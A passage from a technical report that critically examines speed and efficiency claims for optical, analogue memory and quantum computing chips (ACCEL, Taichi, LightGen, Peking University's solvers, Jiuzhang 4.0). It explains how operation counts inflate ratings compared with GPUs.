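The larger number treats the optics as a full matrix that connects every point on a mask to every photodiode. With a multiplication and an addition for each connection, the count is

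400 × 400 × 1,024 × 2 ≈ 3.28 × 10⁸ operations.

Dividing the number of operations by 72 nanoseconds gives 4,550 TOPS. The electronic layer adds only about 6,000 operations, so the researchers credit the optics with more than 99 per cent of the computing.

A digital chip that multiplied by such a matrix could set all 164 million weights independently. ACCEL's two masks have a total of 320,000 adjustable points, about 0.2 per cent as many, so they can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible matrices. The operation count also depends more on the size of the mask than on the difficulty of the task. For handwritten digits, Chen's group used a mask of 264 × 264 points, and the same counting method gives 143 million operations, or 595 TOPS. But the digit images have only 28 × 28 pixels, and counting connections from those pixels gives 1.6 million operations, or about 7 TOPS, for the same result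 in the same time.

The vehicle test also shows that such a count is a poor measure of what the optics contribute. In good light, the electronic layer without the masks was only 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the complete chip. The masks helped much more in dim light, because they concentrate the light on a few photodiodes.

The 301 TOPS figure uses the LeNet-equivalent count, so it measures how much digital work ACCEL replaces. By this count ACCEL is about as fast as an A100 at its 312 TOPS peak, which agrees with the comparison of 72 and 70 nanoseconds. The figure depends on the choice of LeNet. If another network reached 82 per cent accuracy with half the operations, ACCEL's equivalent speed would halve.

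In *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) later proposed a method similar to the LeNet-equivalent count for the whole field. They argue that researchers should find a digital network that performs as well as the optics, then compare time and energy per result. They tested another diffractive system, an image generator, this way and found that a digital network needing only about 0.56 million operations per image matched a mask with 160,000 points. Of the 16 optical computing papers they reviewed, seven state speed or efficiency using operations counted from the optics or from a simulation of the optics.

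By these standards, the timed test is better evidence than either TOPS rating because both chips did the same job at the same accuracy. Hadia and colleagues label the 4,550 TOPS figure "not a general GEMM benchmark" (GEMM is general matrix multiplication). They also decline to calculate any speed ratio between GPUs and the optical chips in their survey.

### Where low latency matters

Chen and colleagues defend testing one image at a time because a self-driving car cannot collect future images to fill a batch. A batch size of one is indeed the right choice for a system that must react to each image. The test also leaves out one of ACCEL's advantages, since its 72 nanoseconds include detecting the light, whereas a GPU has to wait for a camera to take the picture and digitise it. Ma and colleagues therefore classify ACCEL as a sensing system, and note that such systems usually compete with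 a camera and processor together.

Driving is a weak example, however, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves less than 8 millimetres in the 0.26 milliseconds that the A100 needs. The GPU could also keep up with a camera taking 1,000 pictures a second, or one every millisecond, while processing each image individually. Saving energy would be more useful in a car than saving another quarter of a millisecond.

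Some machines do need faster decisions, such as cell sorters, which photograph cells and choose where each one goes. *Real-Time Cell Sorting with Scalable In Situ FPGA-Accelerated Deep Learning* (2025) describes a system that analyses each image in 14.5 microseconds and handles 81,000 images a second. The system uses an FPGA, a reconfigurable digital chip that, unlike a GPU, does not have to start a new program for each image.

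FPGAs are therefore a tougher comparison for ACCEL than GPUs are. The low-cost FPGA in the digit-recognition study took 0.1375 microseconds per image and was 87.4 per cent accurate. ACCEL needs 0.24 microseconds for ten categories and reached 90.9 per cent without its digital layer. *ExitLUT* (2026) describes an FPGA network that decides in an average of 2.66 nanoseconds on a small physics dataset, so nanosecond decisions do not require optics. However, these digital systems start with numbers already on the chip, so they don't have to capture an image, and their inputs are smaller than the ImageNet photographs. ACCEL's more distinctive strength is that it processes a large image before it has to be digitised.

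That reduces the energy used by converters. According to Tsinghua University, one conversion uses several orders of magnitude more energy than an optical multiplication. In simulations on handwritten digits, ACCEL's optics reduced the number of converters needed by 98 per cent without lowering accuracy. The researchers also lit the vehicle images with a mobile phone's flashlight instead of a laser, and ACCEL identified the direction correctly in 85 of 100 tests. This matters outside the laboratory, where scenes are rarely lit by a laser.

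The hardware also has room to improve. The light-sensitive area covers only about 9 per cent of the photodiode grid. A newer manufacturing process would reduce the control circuit's power use, and computing the outputs in parallel would remove the delay for each extra category. These changes would make ACCEL a better image sensor, but they would not let it train a network.

### The distance to a large model

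Chen and colleagues do not claim that ACCEL can train a neural network. Its masks are fixed, and its other weights can only be +1 or −1, so it cannot store the tiny changes that a training step makes. Users can give it a new task by replacing the binary weights with new ones worked out on a conventional computer. One shared set of masks handled all three ten-category datasets with only a slight loss of accuracy.

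ACCEL would also be far from able to run a large model that has already been trained. A language model that uses a trillion weights per token performs about 2 trillion operations for each token, some 90,000 times the LeNet-equivalent work ACCEL does on one image. ACCEL's rewritable memory holds 16,384 binary weights, or 2 kilobytes. Chen and colleagues propose building larger networks by connecting several ACCELs, using a light source and an array of tiny mirrors to turn each chip's electrical output back into light for the next. Each link would add time and energy not included in the 72 nanoseconds and 4.38 nanojoules.

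## Speeds calculated from operation counts: Taichi and LightGen

Readers can check ACCEL's TOPS rating against its timed test, but the claims for two later chips depend more heavily on ratings. Taichi, a 2024 chip from Tsinghua University, is rated at 160 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). LightGen, a 2025 chip from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is rated at 35,700 TOPS and 664 TOPS/W. An A100 reaches 312 TOPS and about 0.8 TOPS/W at its BF16 peak. Light crossing a mask does not perform operations one at a time, so researchers have to choose a rule for counting them.

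### How a mask gets credit for operations

Hadia and colleagues describe a fixed optical structure as a matrix, D, which depends on the structure's shape and material. If **a** lists the amplitudes of the light waves going in and **b** lists those coming out, then **b** = D**a**. If D has m rows and n columns, each pass of light through the structure is usually counted as 2mn operations, as Chen's group did for ACCEL.

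A device with two mask points and two output points shows the problem. Suppose that without a mask, the spacing between the points gives

b₁ = 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂
b₂ = 0.6a₁ − 0.8a₂

If the mask halves the amplitude at the first point, the device computes

b₁ = 0.4a₁ + 0.6a₂
b₂ = 0.3a₁ − 0.8a₂

The rule credits the device with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 operations. A digital layer of this size has four weights, and a programmer can give each of them any value. The mask has only two settings, and each one changes two weights together. No setting would turn the 0.3 into zero and leave the 0.4 alone. The gap widens as the device grows:

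| Mask points and output points | Operations credited per pass | Weights in a digital matrix | Settings on the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 33.6 million | 16.8 million | 4,096 |

Adding masks provides more settings but doesn't necessarily make the network deeper. Ma and colleagues point out that when the input sets the amplitude of the light, a stack of masks performs a single linear transformation, equivalent to one layer of a digital network. A computer could multiply the masks' matrices together in advance and store the result, but a mask-by-mask count of operations would be five times as high for five masks as for one.

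By the same rule, a sheet of frosted glass would have an enormous rating, because it scatters light from every point on one side to many points on the other. Some researchers compute with scattering materials. *TRON* (2026) describes one such network and warns that its optical counts are only equivalents of digital operations, because the main transformation is a large fixed matrix and the input device handles only one bit per point. The counts also leave out the electronics.

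*Large-scale photonic computing with nonlinear disordered media* (2023) is an extreme case. On one dataset, the researchers counted about 470 billion optical operations and 70,000 electronic ones. They trained only the electronic part, which has 35,000 weights. The total works out to about 13 million operations per trained weight for each input, compared with two in an ordinary digital layer. The researchers acknowledge that the "actual useful" operations are hard to identify.

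These counts roughly indicate how much arithmetic a straightforward digital simulation of the optics would need. But a user who wants a picture classified doesn't need that simulation. The LeNet-equivalent count for ACCEL was an attempt to measure the useful work instead.

### What a photonic neuron is

Taichi's largest network has 13.96 million neurons, and LightGen has more than two million. In machine learning, a neuron is the unit that computes one of a layer's outputs. Ma and colleagues explain that it is natural in diffractive optics to call each controllable point on a mask a neuron.

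The two meanings of "neuron" give very different impressions of Taichi's size. A digital layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096 neurons and 16.8 million weights. The closest digital counterpart to an optical neuron is a weight, and if each one is counted that way, Taichi's 13.96 million neurons amount to fewer weights than one such layer has. If they were counted as digital neurons, they would fill about 3,400 of these layers.

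### Taichi: one network spread over thousands of units

Taichi combines the diffractive and interference methods. A fixed diffractive section first condenses light carrying an image of up to 64 × 64 points, which avoids the need for a large interferometer mesh. A small mesh of adjustable interferometers then multiplies the condensed signal by a matrix, and a second diffractive section spreads the result out again.

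A Taichi unit has 4,256 neurons, of which 3.8 per cent are reconfigurable, according to Chen and Shen (2024) in *Large-scale distributed diffractive-interference hybrid photonic chiplets*. That is about 160 neurons, and the rest, almost exactly 4,096 (64 × 64), are fixed at manufacture.

The network of 13.96 million neurons is therefore equivalent to 3,280 units. The designers divide a large task into subtasks, run these on separate units and combine the answers. Tsinghua University's *Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence* (2024) calls the method a binary encoding protocol. Binary codes suit this because a few yes-or-no answers can distinguish many categories, with eleven enough for 2,048.

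A laboratory with fewer than 3,280 units could run the subtasks in turn, but the network would take longer to produce each answer. This delay does not change the TOPS/W rating, because repeating a run increases the operations and the energy in the same proportion. Tsinghua also mentions networks of up to 10 billion neurons, equivalent to about 2.3 million units.

Splitting the work does have a technical advantage. Errors in analogue hardware build up from layer to layer, so the designers made the network broad and shallow. Chen and Shen report that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, four distributed layers were nearly as accurate as VGG-16, a 16-layer digital network. Earlier photonic circuits had mostly handled tasks such as telling four vowels or ten digits apart.

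Taichi's main test used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The chip sorted the characters into 1,623 categories with 91.89 per cent accuracy. It also scored 87.74 per cent on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, a much harder test than ACCEL's three-category one. The researchers had resized or cropped the images to fit the hardware, according to *Data from: Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence* (2024), and the ImageNet photographs measured only 64 × 64 pixels.

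For music, the researchers used 413 clips of Bach chorales and treated choosing each note as a classification problem. The system started from random noise and revised the music over 500 rounds, raising the music's score for resemblance to Bach from 6.61 to 95.17 per cent. Other networks produced pictures in a painter's style and converted lettering between fonts.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the phrase in the paper's title, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Each of Taichi's networks did one narrow job. Tsinghua's announcement nevertheless describes classification and content generation as "complex on-chip AGI tasks" that Taichi has solved. The paper's abstract can be read more modestly, as proposing hardware that might one day support AGI.

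Tsinghua calls Taichi's 160 TOPS/W "on-chip" efficiency and attributes it partly to the passive encoding of the input. The figure is therefore not directly comparable to a GPU's rating, which includes the power for memory and control circuits. Taken at face value, it is about 200 times the rating of an A100 in BF16, but only 16 times that of a Rubin GPU in FP8.

Chen and Shen call Taichi "a highly promising approach" and expect the next step to be integration across a whole wafer. They know the field well but have a stake in it. Chen works at Tsinghua, and Shen, whose group built the 56-interferometer chip in 2017, founded the photonic computing company Lightelligence.

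### LightGen: pictures from a few beams of light

LightGen comes from a team led by Yitong Chen, the first author of the ACCEL paper. LightGen's design resembles a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and generates a new image from such a list. The set of possible lists is called the latent space.

Lightelligence's *All-optical chips for large-scale intelligent vision generation* (2026) explains how LightGen does this with light. An encoder made of metasurfaces, thin layers patterned with structures smaller than a wavelength, condenses the image onto an array of optical fibres. Each fibre is so narrow that light can travel through it in only one pattern, so whatever detail arrives, only one brightness and one phase (the timing of the wave) come out. In one experiment the encoder reduced pictures of dogs to 100 dimensions, and dogs with similar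 coats ended up close together. A second optical section turns the light from the fibres into a picture.

Earlier systems usually needed electronics to change the number of values between one stage and the next, so doing it with fibres is an advance. LightGen also performed an unusual range of tasks for an optical chip. It generated 512 × 512 colour pictures of animals, removed noise, transferred artistic styles and produced 256 × 256 views of furnished rooms.

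The approach has a mathematical limit, however. If the generating section consists only of fixed masks, the light wave it produces is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, one for each fibre:

picture brightness = |z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + … + z₁₀₀p₁₀₀|²

Here each z is the amplitude and phase of the light from one fibre, and each p is the wave pattern the masks make from it. Squaring the sum lets the patterns interact, which adds some variety. A digital generator applies nonlinear functions between dozens of layers, so it can build an image in much more complicated ways.

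Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator from 2022 and one of the models in LightGen's comparison, has about a billion weights. It starts from noise and runs a large network many times, with a text prompt guiding each step. Most newer image and video models are larger. LightGen has about two million optical neurons, and the comparison covers specific tasks, such as generating animals. Lightelligence reports that a classifier recognised the generated animals about as accurately as real test images. This shows that they look like the right animals, but not how varied the pictures are or how well a system follows a written request.

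### How the hundredfold comparison works

Chen and colleagues describe LightGen's more than hundredfold advantage in speed and energy as "measured end-to-end", which is a stronger claim than one based on counting operations in the optics alone. Shanghai Jiao Tong University also says the team measured time and energy for the whole process while matching the picture quality of Stable Diffusion and of NeRF, a digital method for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes.

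The ratings support the claim that the energy figure covers more than the chip. Dividing 35,700 TOPS by 664 TOPS/W gives about 54 watts, far more than passive optics would need. That power probably includes at least some of the equipment around the chip, such as the light source or the spatial light modulator, which writes the input image onto the light beam. Dividing 35,700 TOPS by the rated density of 262 TOPS per square millimetre gives an area of about 136 square millimetres. That area excludes the external equipment, so the density is little help in estimating how much computing would fit in a rack.

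The choice of digital model matters more for LightGen than batch size does. Neither the abstract nor the university's announcement gives the batch size, but a model as large as Stable Diffusion gives a GPU much more work per image than LeNet does, so larger batches would probably narrow the gap less than they did for ACCEL. Stable Diffusion can draw almost anything, but a user who only wants animals doesn't need that much capacity. A much smaller digital generator might match LightGen on LightGen's tasks and run far faster than Stable Diffusion.

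Researchers rarely test an optical system by replacing only its optical part with a digital module and leaving the rest unchanged. None of the 16 papers that Ma and colleagues reviewed did this, though four compared a complete digital model with a system whose own digital processing was simple. Without such tests, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the optics.

Comparing LightGen with a newer GPU would also narrow the gap in speed. LightGen's 35,700 TOPS is 114 times the A100's BF16 peak, but only about twice the FP8 peak of one Rubin GPU and almost equal to Rubin's 4-bit peak of 35,000. LightGen's rated efficiency is about 70 times Rubin's in FP8. If the operations behind the rating correspond to useful work, LightGen would keep much more of its energy advantage than of its speed advantage against the newer GPU.

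### Theoretical peaks

The calculated speed of the same optics can vary greatly with the equipment that feeds them. Lightelligence reports that a faster light modulator would raise LightGen's theoretical speed to 5.69 billion TOPS, about 159,000 times the experimental figure. At that rate, one chip would take about 24 hours to complete as many operations as the Grok 4 training run. It would still have only two million neurons, and a camera would have to record its pictures 159,000 times as fast as in the experiment.

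*Multi-channel Optical Vision Model* (2026) shows the arithmetic for another system, counting each pass of light as 5.2 billion operations. At that count, the current system's 0.313 TOPS works out to 60 passes a second. It uses 30 watts, so its efficiency is about 0.01 TOPS/W, roughly 1/75 of the A100's. The theoretical speed of 1,369 TOPS would require about 262,000 passes a second. The theoretical efficiency of 46 TOPS/W assumes that power consumption would stay about the same.

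A chip from the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics attracted attention in June 2025 for a theoretical peak of 2,560 TOPS. In *Parallel optical computing capable of 100-wavelength multiplexing*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2025) sent many wavelengths of light through the same chip, each carrying its own data. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Scientists Develop World's First Ultra-high Parallel Optical Computing Chip* (2025) gives this peak for an optical clock speed of 50 gigahertz and compares it with Nvidia's advanced GPUs.

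With 100 wavelengths, the peak is 512 operations per wavelength per clock cycle, the number needed to multiply a vector by a 16-by-16 matrix. This count is more defensible than one for a fixed mask because the chip is reconfigurable. Applying one matrix to 100 streams of data is also much like processing a batch on a GPU.

Supplying the data would be the hard part. If the matrix has 16 inputs, the chip would need 80 trillion input values a second. At one byte each, that is 80 terabytes a second, about four times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, and the results would have to come out just as fast. The Academy suggests that the ideal uses are devices that handle little data but need quick responses, such as network switches and drone swarms. A later design by Yu, Wan and colleagues combines multiple wavelengths with several processing cores so that one processor can carry out different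 instructions on different data at once.

| Device | Kind of figure | TOPS | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-channel vision system | Current system | 0.313 | 0.01 |
| Multi-channel vision system | Theoretical | 1,369 | 46 |
| Taichi | "On-chip" | – | 160 |
| LightGen | Experiment | 35,700 | 664 |
| LightGen, faster modulator | Theoretical | 5.69 billion | – |
| Shanghai 100-wavelength chip | Theoretical | 2,560 | – |
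| Nvidia Rubin, FP8 | Published peak | 17,500 | 9.7 |

### The trade-off between speed and complexity

Sun, Yang and colleagues from the LightGen team explain in *Photonic computing chips under the speed-complexity trade-off* (2026) that a system runs closest to the physical speed limit when nearly all the computing is done with light. But complex tasks need powerful nonlinear operations, programmability, large scale and low noise, which are all hard to achieve with optics alone. Electronics can provide them, though converting signals and controlling the chip take extra time and power.

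The LightGen paper presents the chip as a way to ease this trade-off, because light passes from the encoder to the generator without a conversion in between. That removes one bottleneck but leaves another at the input. If a faster modulator alone could make the system 159,000 times faster, the present chip is idle between images almost all the time.

*A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) indicates how much energy the electronics use. The researchers, from IBM and two German universities, modelled three kinds of programmable photonic chip, including the converters that link them to digital equipment. Under assumptions they call "optimistic but realistic", their upper estimates were 15, 10 and 0.4 TOPS/W for 8-bit inputs and outputs and weights of roughly 4 bits. The highest of these falls between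 Rubin's peak efficiencies in 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

Comparing these estimates with the 160 and 664 TOPS/W ratings helps explain how such high ratings arise, but it does not disprove them, because the three designs are not diffractive. The 2mn rule counts 4,096 operations per signal conversion for a diffractive device with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. If a digital network could do the same job with a hundredth of the operations, the device's useful efficiency would be a hundredth of its rating.

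Other researchers are trying to make diffractive chips programmable, which would make their operation counts more meaningful. The abstract in *Data from: Diffractive tensorized unit for million-TOPS general-purpose computing* (2025) calls the lack of on-chip reconfigurability a major obstacle to general-purpose use. It describes a processor that multiplies arbitrary matrices of size 1,024 with an average error of about one in a million, and claims a thousand times the throughput of conventional processors. The processor's tasks include generating language, which is closer to today's main use of AI, but the scale is tiny. In the simulations, the system received 4 to 16 words from sources such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and predicted the next 2 to 8.

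## Speed-ups on specialised mathematics: analogue memory chips and quantum processors

LightGen was at least compared with GPUs on a job that people use GPUs for. Other headline claims are based on mathematical problems that suit the new hardware unusually well, such as solving systems of equations or sampling from a quantum device. They also rely heavily on projections, which are figures calculated for something nobody has built or run, such as a larger chip or a supercomputer calculation that would take longer than the age of the universe.

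| Device | What the researchers measured | What they calculated | Headline factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking University's equation solver | Inversion of a 16 × 16 matrix at 24-bit precision | Speed on larger matrices | 1,000 |
| Peking University's phase-change chip | Part of the running time | The rest, by simulation | 478 |
| Jiuzhang 4.0 quantum processor | One sample every 25.6 microseconds | The supercomputer's time | More than 10⁴⁸ |
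| CHIPX photonic chip | No benchmark in the press reports | No calculation in the press reports | 1,000 |

### Solving equations with a grid of resistors

The solver that Zuo and colleagues described in 2025 comes from Zhong Sun's group at Peking University. It uses an analogue memory array in reverse, finding the voltages that would produce given currents. Mathematically, it solves A**x** = **b** for **x**, given a matrix A and a list of numbers **b**.

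*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains the circuit in a section that Sun co-wrote. Amplifiers connect the rows of the grid back to its columns. If the currents in a row don't balance the input, that row's amplifier changes its output voltage, which also changes the currents in the other rows. When every row balances, the voltages settle at the solution. Ideally this takes the same time for a large matrix as for a small one, whereas the arithmetic in the usual digital method grows with the cube of the number of equations.

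The solution is only approximate, because the stored conductances are imprecise. According to ENTECH Online's *Revolutionizing Matrix Solving*, the memory cells, made on a 40-nanometre process, have only eight conductance levels. Sun's group therefore uses iterative refinement. The system multiplies the rough solution by A at high precision and subtracts the result from **b**. It then feeds the difference back into the rough solver, adds the answer to the previous solution, and repeats the process.

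The equations 4x + y = 9 and 2x + 3y = 7 have the solution x = 2 and y = 1. The exact inverse of the matrix gives x = 0.3 × 9 − 0.1 × 7 and y = −0.2 × 9 + 0.4 × 7. If the analogue circuit is 10 per cent off in two places, using 0.27 instead of 0.3 and 0.44 instead of 0.4, its first answer is x = 1.73 and y = 1.28. Putting these values into the equations gives 8.2 and 7.3 instead of 9 and 7, so the shortfalls are 0.8 and −0.3. The same faulty circuit turns these shortfalls into corrections of 0.246 and −0.292, which bring the next answer much closer, to x = 1.976 and y = 0.988.

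| Pass | x | y | Shortfall, first equation | Shortfall, second equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.28 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 1.976 | 0.988 | 0.108 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 1.9968 | 1.0034 | 0.0096 | −0.0036 |
| 4 | 1.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 |

The circuit's errors are proportional to the shortfall, so they shrink along with it, even though the circuit itself never becomes more accurate. The final precision depends on the multiplication that measures the shortfall. To multiply precisely with imprecise cells, the researchers use bit slicing, which spreads the digits of each number over several cells. With eight levels per cell, 53 is stored as 6 and 5, because 53 = 6 × 8 + 5. To multiply it by 7, the arrays calculate 6 × 7 = 42 and 5 × 7 = 35, and the system combines them as 42 × 8 + 35 = 371. A 24-bit number needs eight such cells.

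Sun's group inverted a 16-by-16 matrix on the hardware at 24-bit precision, and 张 reports a relative error of around one in ten million after ten iterations. Each iteration removed about four fifths of the remaining error on average. The 24-bit precision is a real advance for analogue computing, which is usually limited to a few bits, and it matches the number of significant bits in the standard 32-bit digital format.

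Some matrices are much harder. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.01y = 2.01 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. If a memory cell stores 1.02 instead of 1.01, an error of 1 per cent, the circuit gives x = 1.5, y = 0.5. Refinement still works, but each pass only halves the error, so reaching one part in ten million would take about 24 passes. Ulmann and colleagues note that such matrices may need extra processing before the solver can handle them.

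### From 16 rows to 128

The thousandfold speed-up is a projection for 128-by-128 matrices, while the largest matrix inverted on the hardware was 16-by-16. It is the paper's best case, and the comparison is with a single GPU core. The claimed hundredfold gain in energy efficiency comes from the same benchmarking.

The researchers expect the advantage to grow mainly because the two methods scale differently. Going from a matrix with 32 rows to one with 128 takes 64 times as much digital arithmetic. The analogue circuit should settle as quickly as before, but it has to settle four times as often because it finds the inverse one column at a time. On this reasoning, the gap widens 16-fold. The rest of the thousandfold advantage has to come from any lead the solver has at 32 rows and from the faster circuits the projection assumes.

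The projected advantage disappears when the solver is compared with all the cores of an H100, since a thousand cores' worth of work is only about 6 per cent of the chip's capacity. *Science and Technology Daily*'s claim that the solver does a GPU's daily work in a minute weakens for the same reason, because the whole H100 could do one core's daily work in about five seconds. A manufacturer could put many solvers on one chip, and a fair comparison would then depend on how many fit in the GPU's area and power budget, including their amplifiers and converters.

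The GPU could also use iterative refinement. Programmers already compute a rough solution in a fast 16-bit format and its remaining error in a more precise one, so a benchmark that keeps the GPU at high precision throughout would understate its speed.

Scaling up the array is also difficult. *BlockAMC* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to manufacturing and yield limits and to device imperfections, and instead divides a large matrix into blocks that fit on small arrays. Splitting a matrix into four blocks replaces one solution with three half-size solutions and two multiplications, all done in sequence. Going from 128 rows to 16 takes three rounds of splitting, or 3³ = 27 small solutions for each column, and a computer has to prepare some of the blocks beforehand. This method makes large problems possible but loses part of the speed advantage that the projection relies on.

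Each new matrix also has to be written into the memory before the circuit can solve anything. Frequent rewriting wears the memory, and Ulmann and colleagues describe it as slow and energy-intensive. A solver that reuses one matrix for thousands of inputs can spread the time and energy of writing it across them, unlike a solver that gets a new matrix for each problem.

### Where matrix inversion is useful

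The most convincing use for the solver is in wireless networks. A base station with many antennas receives a different mixture of its users' signals at each one. If H describes how the signals mix and **y** lists what the antennas receive, a standard estimate of what the users sent is

**x** = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ**y**

where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. For 128 antennas and 16 users, the matrix to invert has only 16 rows and columns, the size already demonstrated. Zuo and Sun (2025), in *RRAM-Based Analog Matrix Computing for Massive MIMO Signal Processing*, also propose using inversion circuits for precoding, in which the station adjusts its outgoing signals so that each user receives the right one. Sun's group has tested the solver on signal detection and, as Peking University reports, found that it performed about as well as digital processors. The matrix changes as people move around,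 so rewriting speed matters here as well.

The link to AI is weaker. Ordinary training involves no matrix inversion at all, because it adjusts each weight using only that weight's own gradient. Second-order methods replace the usual update, w ← w − ηg, with

**w** ← **w** − ηH⁻¹**g**

where H now stands for a matrix describing how the gradients change as the weights change. This can reduce the number of training steps. 张 quotes Sun's argument that solving matrix equations is the core of second-order training, just as matrix multiplication is the core of inference. Ulmann and colleagues cite research in which analogue inversion significantly shortened second-order training compared with purely digital methods.

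For a model with a trillion weights, the full H would have a trillion rows, so practical methods use smaller matrices for each layer. Even then, inversion is a small part of the work. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a training step on B tokens takes 6 × 4,096² × B operations. Inverting a matrix with n rows takes roughly 2n³, and a typical method needs two such matrices per layer. The ratio of inversion to ordinary arithmetic is

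(4 × 4,096³) ÷ (6 × 4,096² × B) = 2,731 ÷ B

With 4 million tokens per step, which is realistic for a large run, that is about 0.07 per cent. Inversion's share of the running time can be larger, because GPUs invert matrices less efficiently than they multiply them and some methods need more complicated operations. But software can reduce that share by reusing an inverse for many steps. Muon, an optimiser that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used to train its Kimi K2 model, performs a related operation using only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well.

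A much faster solver could still help if it made matrix inversion fast enough for a better optimiser to be practical. The gain would come from needing fewer steps and would be nowhere near a thousandfold. The matrices are also a poor fit for the hardware, because dividing one with 4,096 rows into 16-row blocks takes eight rounds of splitting, which means solving 6,561 small systems for each column.

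### A chip that follows a differential equation

Peking University's phase-change chip runs a neural dynamical system, in which a neural network calculates how quickly something changes:

dx/dt = f(x, t)

Here f is the network, and a solver adds up the changes over many short time steps to find where x ends up. In the brain application, x is the positions of the points on a surface mesh, which the network moves until the mesh has the folded shape of the patient's cortex.

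Shorter steps are more accurate but make the calculation take longer, so the solver tries a step, estimates the error and, if the error is too large, tries again with a shorter step. TrendForce's *Chinese Researchers Developed the World’s First Phase-Change Memristor-Based Neural Dynamical System Chip* identifies this search as the slowest part of the calculation. Yang Yuchao's team speeds it up with conductance drift, the gradual change in a memory cell after writing. Drift usually makes stored weights inaccurate, but in phase-change cells it is predictable enough for the team to use it to carry out the search. A second part of the same memory array stores the network's weights and does its matrix multiplications.

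The "below 10 milliseconds" result is the time for a single iteration, which the abstract of *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* gives as 2.12 milliseconds with an error tolerance of 10⁻⁷. Reconstructing a whole brain surface takes much longer, though less than half a second, according to Chik. Peking University says the chip runs at 50 megahertz, so one iteration takes about 106,000 clock cycles.

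The 478-fold speed-up over an A100 is partly an estimate, because it rests on simulations as well as measurements. The speed-ups over the A100 (50.38 to 478.18) are about 13.2 times those over specialised hardware (3.82 to 36.27) at both ends of the range. Separate timings would rarely agree so closely, so one range was probably calculated from the other using a fixed scaling factor.

This projection is more credible than the solver's. The team made a working chip for the same task, and engineers can accurately simulate the digital parts of such a system, clock cycle by clock cycle. The explanation for the speed-up is also plausible, because each step depends on the one before, so a GPU cannot do them all at once. Comparing latency makes sense for surgery or a brain–computer interface, where one patient needs a result quickly.

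Large language models do not search for a step size, so this speed-up does not apply to them. Some image generators follow a learned differential equation from noise to a picture, but they usually use a small number of steps fixed in advance. They spend most of their running time on a network far too large to fit in the chip's 0.28 square millimetres of arrays. The researchers also loaded the weights of the chip's network before running it, so the chip's speed is evidence about inference rather than training.

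### Jiuzhang 4.0 and the sampling record

The largest speed-up factors are for quantum computing. On 2 November 2026, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported that the photonic quantum processor Jiuzhang 4.0 had won an award at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. In its headline, the site described the machine as more than 10⁴⁸ times faster than supercomputers (亿亿亿亿亿亿, or 100 million to the sixth power).

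The claim rests on a real experiment, reported in *Robust quantum computational advantage with programmable 3050-photon Gaussian boson sampling* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sent 1,024 pulses of squeezed light, a quantum state in which photons come in pairs, through a network of interferometers and fibre loops. The light spread over 8,176 outputs, and detectors recorded where up to 3,050 photons arrived at a time. Each run produces one random pattern, called a sample, and quantum interference makes some patterns more likely than others.

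Calculating those likelihoods on a digital computer involves a quantity called the hafnian, which is a sum over every way of dividing the photons into pairs. There are 3 ways to pair four photons, 945 ways to pair ten and about 6 × 10³¹ ways to pair fifty. Good algorithms avoid listing all the pairings, but their running time still grows exponentially.

Jiuzhang takes 25.6 microseconds per sample because each sample fills 511 time slots of 50 nanoseconds across the machine's 16 channels. Liu and colleagues project that El Capitan, the American machine they describe as the most powerful supercomputer, would need more than 10⁴² years. Dividing that by 25.6 microseconds gives a ratio of about 10⁵⁴, a million times the headline figure. However, the two times are for different tasks. The 10⁴² years are for building the mathematical model from which a computer could then draw samples, while the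 25.6 microseconds are for producing one sample.

The estimate is well supported. Jiuzhang loses about half its light, and the best classical algorithm exploits this loss by separating out the part of the light that is easy to simulate. Liu's group ran this algorithm on their data and tracked its errors as they enlarged the experiment. The algorithm worked moderately well for the smallest version, with 64 light pulses, but failed for the largest. The group calculates that even a nearly useless simulation of the largest version would take over two million years on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

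However, such estimates apply only to known algorithms. The team behind the first Jiuzhang claimed an advantage of 10¹⁴ in 2020, which *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) translates into 2.5 billion years on the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight. Google had estimated in 2019 that a supercomputer would take 10,000 years to match its Sycamore processor, but GPUs later did the task in 2.9 per cent of the time Sycamore took, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Work on simulating Jiuzhang 4.0 classically has also begun. *Efficient simulation of low-entanglement bosonic Gaussian states in polynomial time* (2025) describes building a central part of the model for the smallest data set on a single workstation, though storing the full model would take more memory than an A100 has. The two larger data sets remained out of reach.

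Even if the estimate always holds, it does not measure speed in AI training. It measures the work a supercomputer would need to do to imitate Jiuzhang, much as the operation counts for diffractive chips measure the work of imitating a mask. Training requires multiplying matrices that the user chooses, getting definite numbers back, changing the weights and repeating the process. Jiuzhang returns random patterns of photons. Its settings are programmable but stay fixed while it collects samples, and it cannot store a model's weights or calculate their gradients.

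Liu and colleagues mention practical applications of this kind of sampling and see it as a building block for a universal quantum computer. Such a computer could run other algorithms, but each would need its own evidence of a speed-up. Their paper gives good evidence for the advantage they claim, which is in sampling.

### The CHIPX chip

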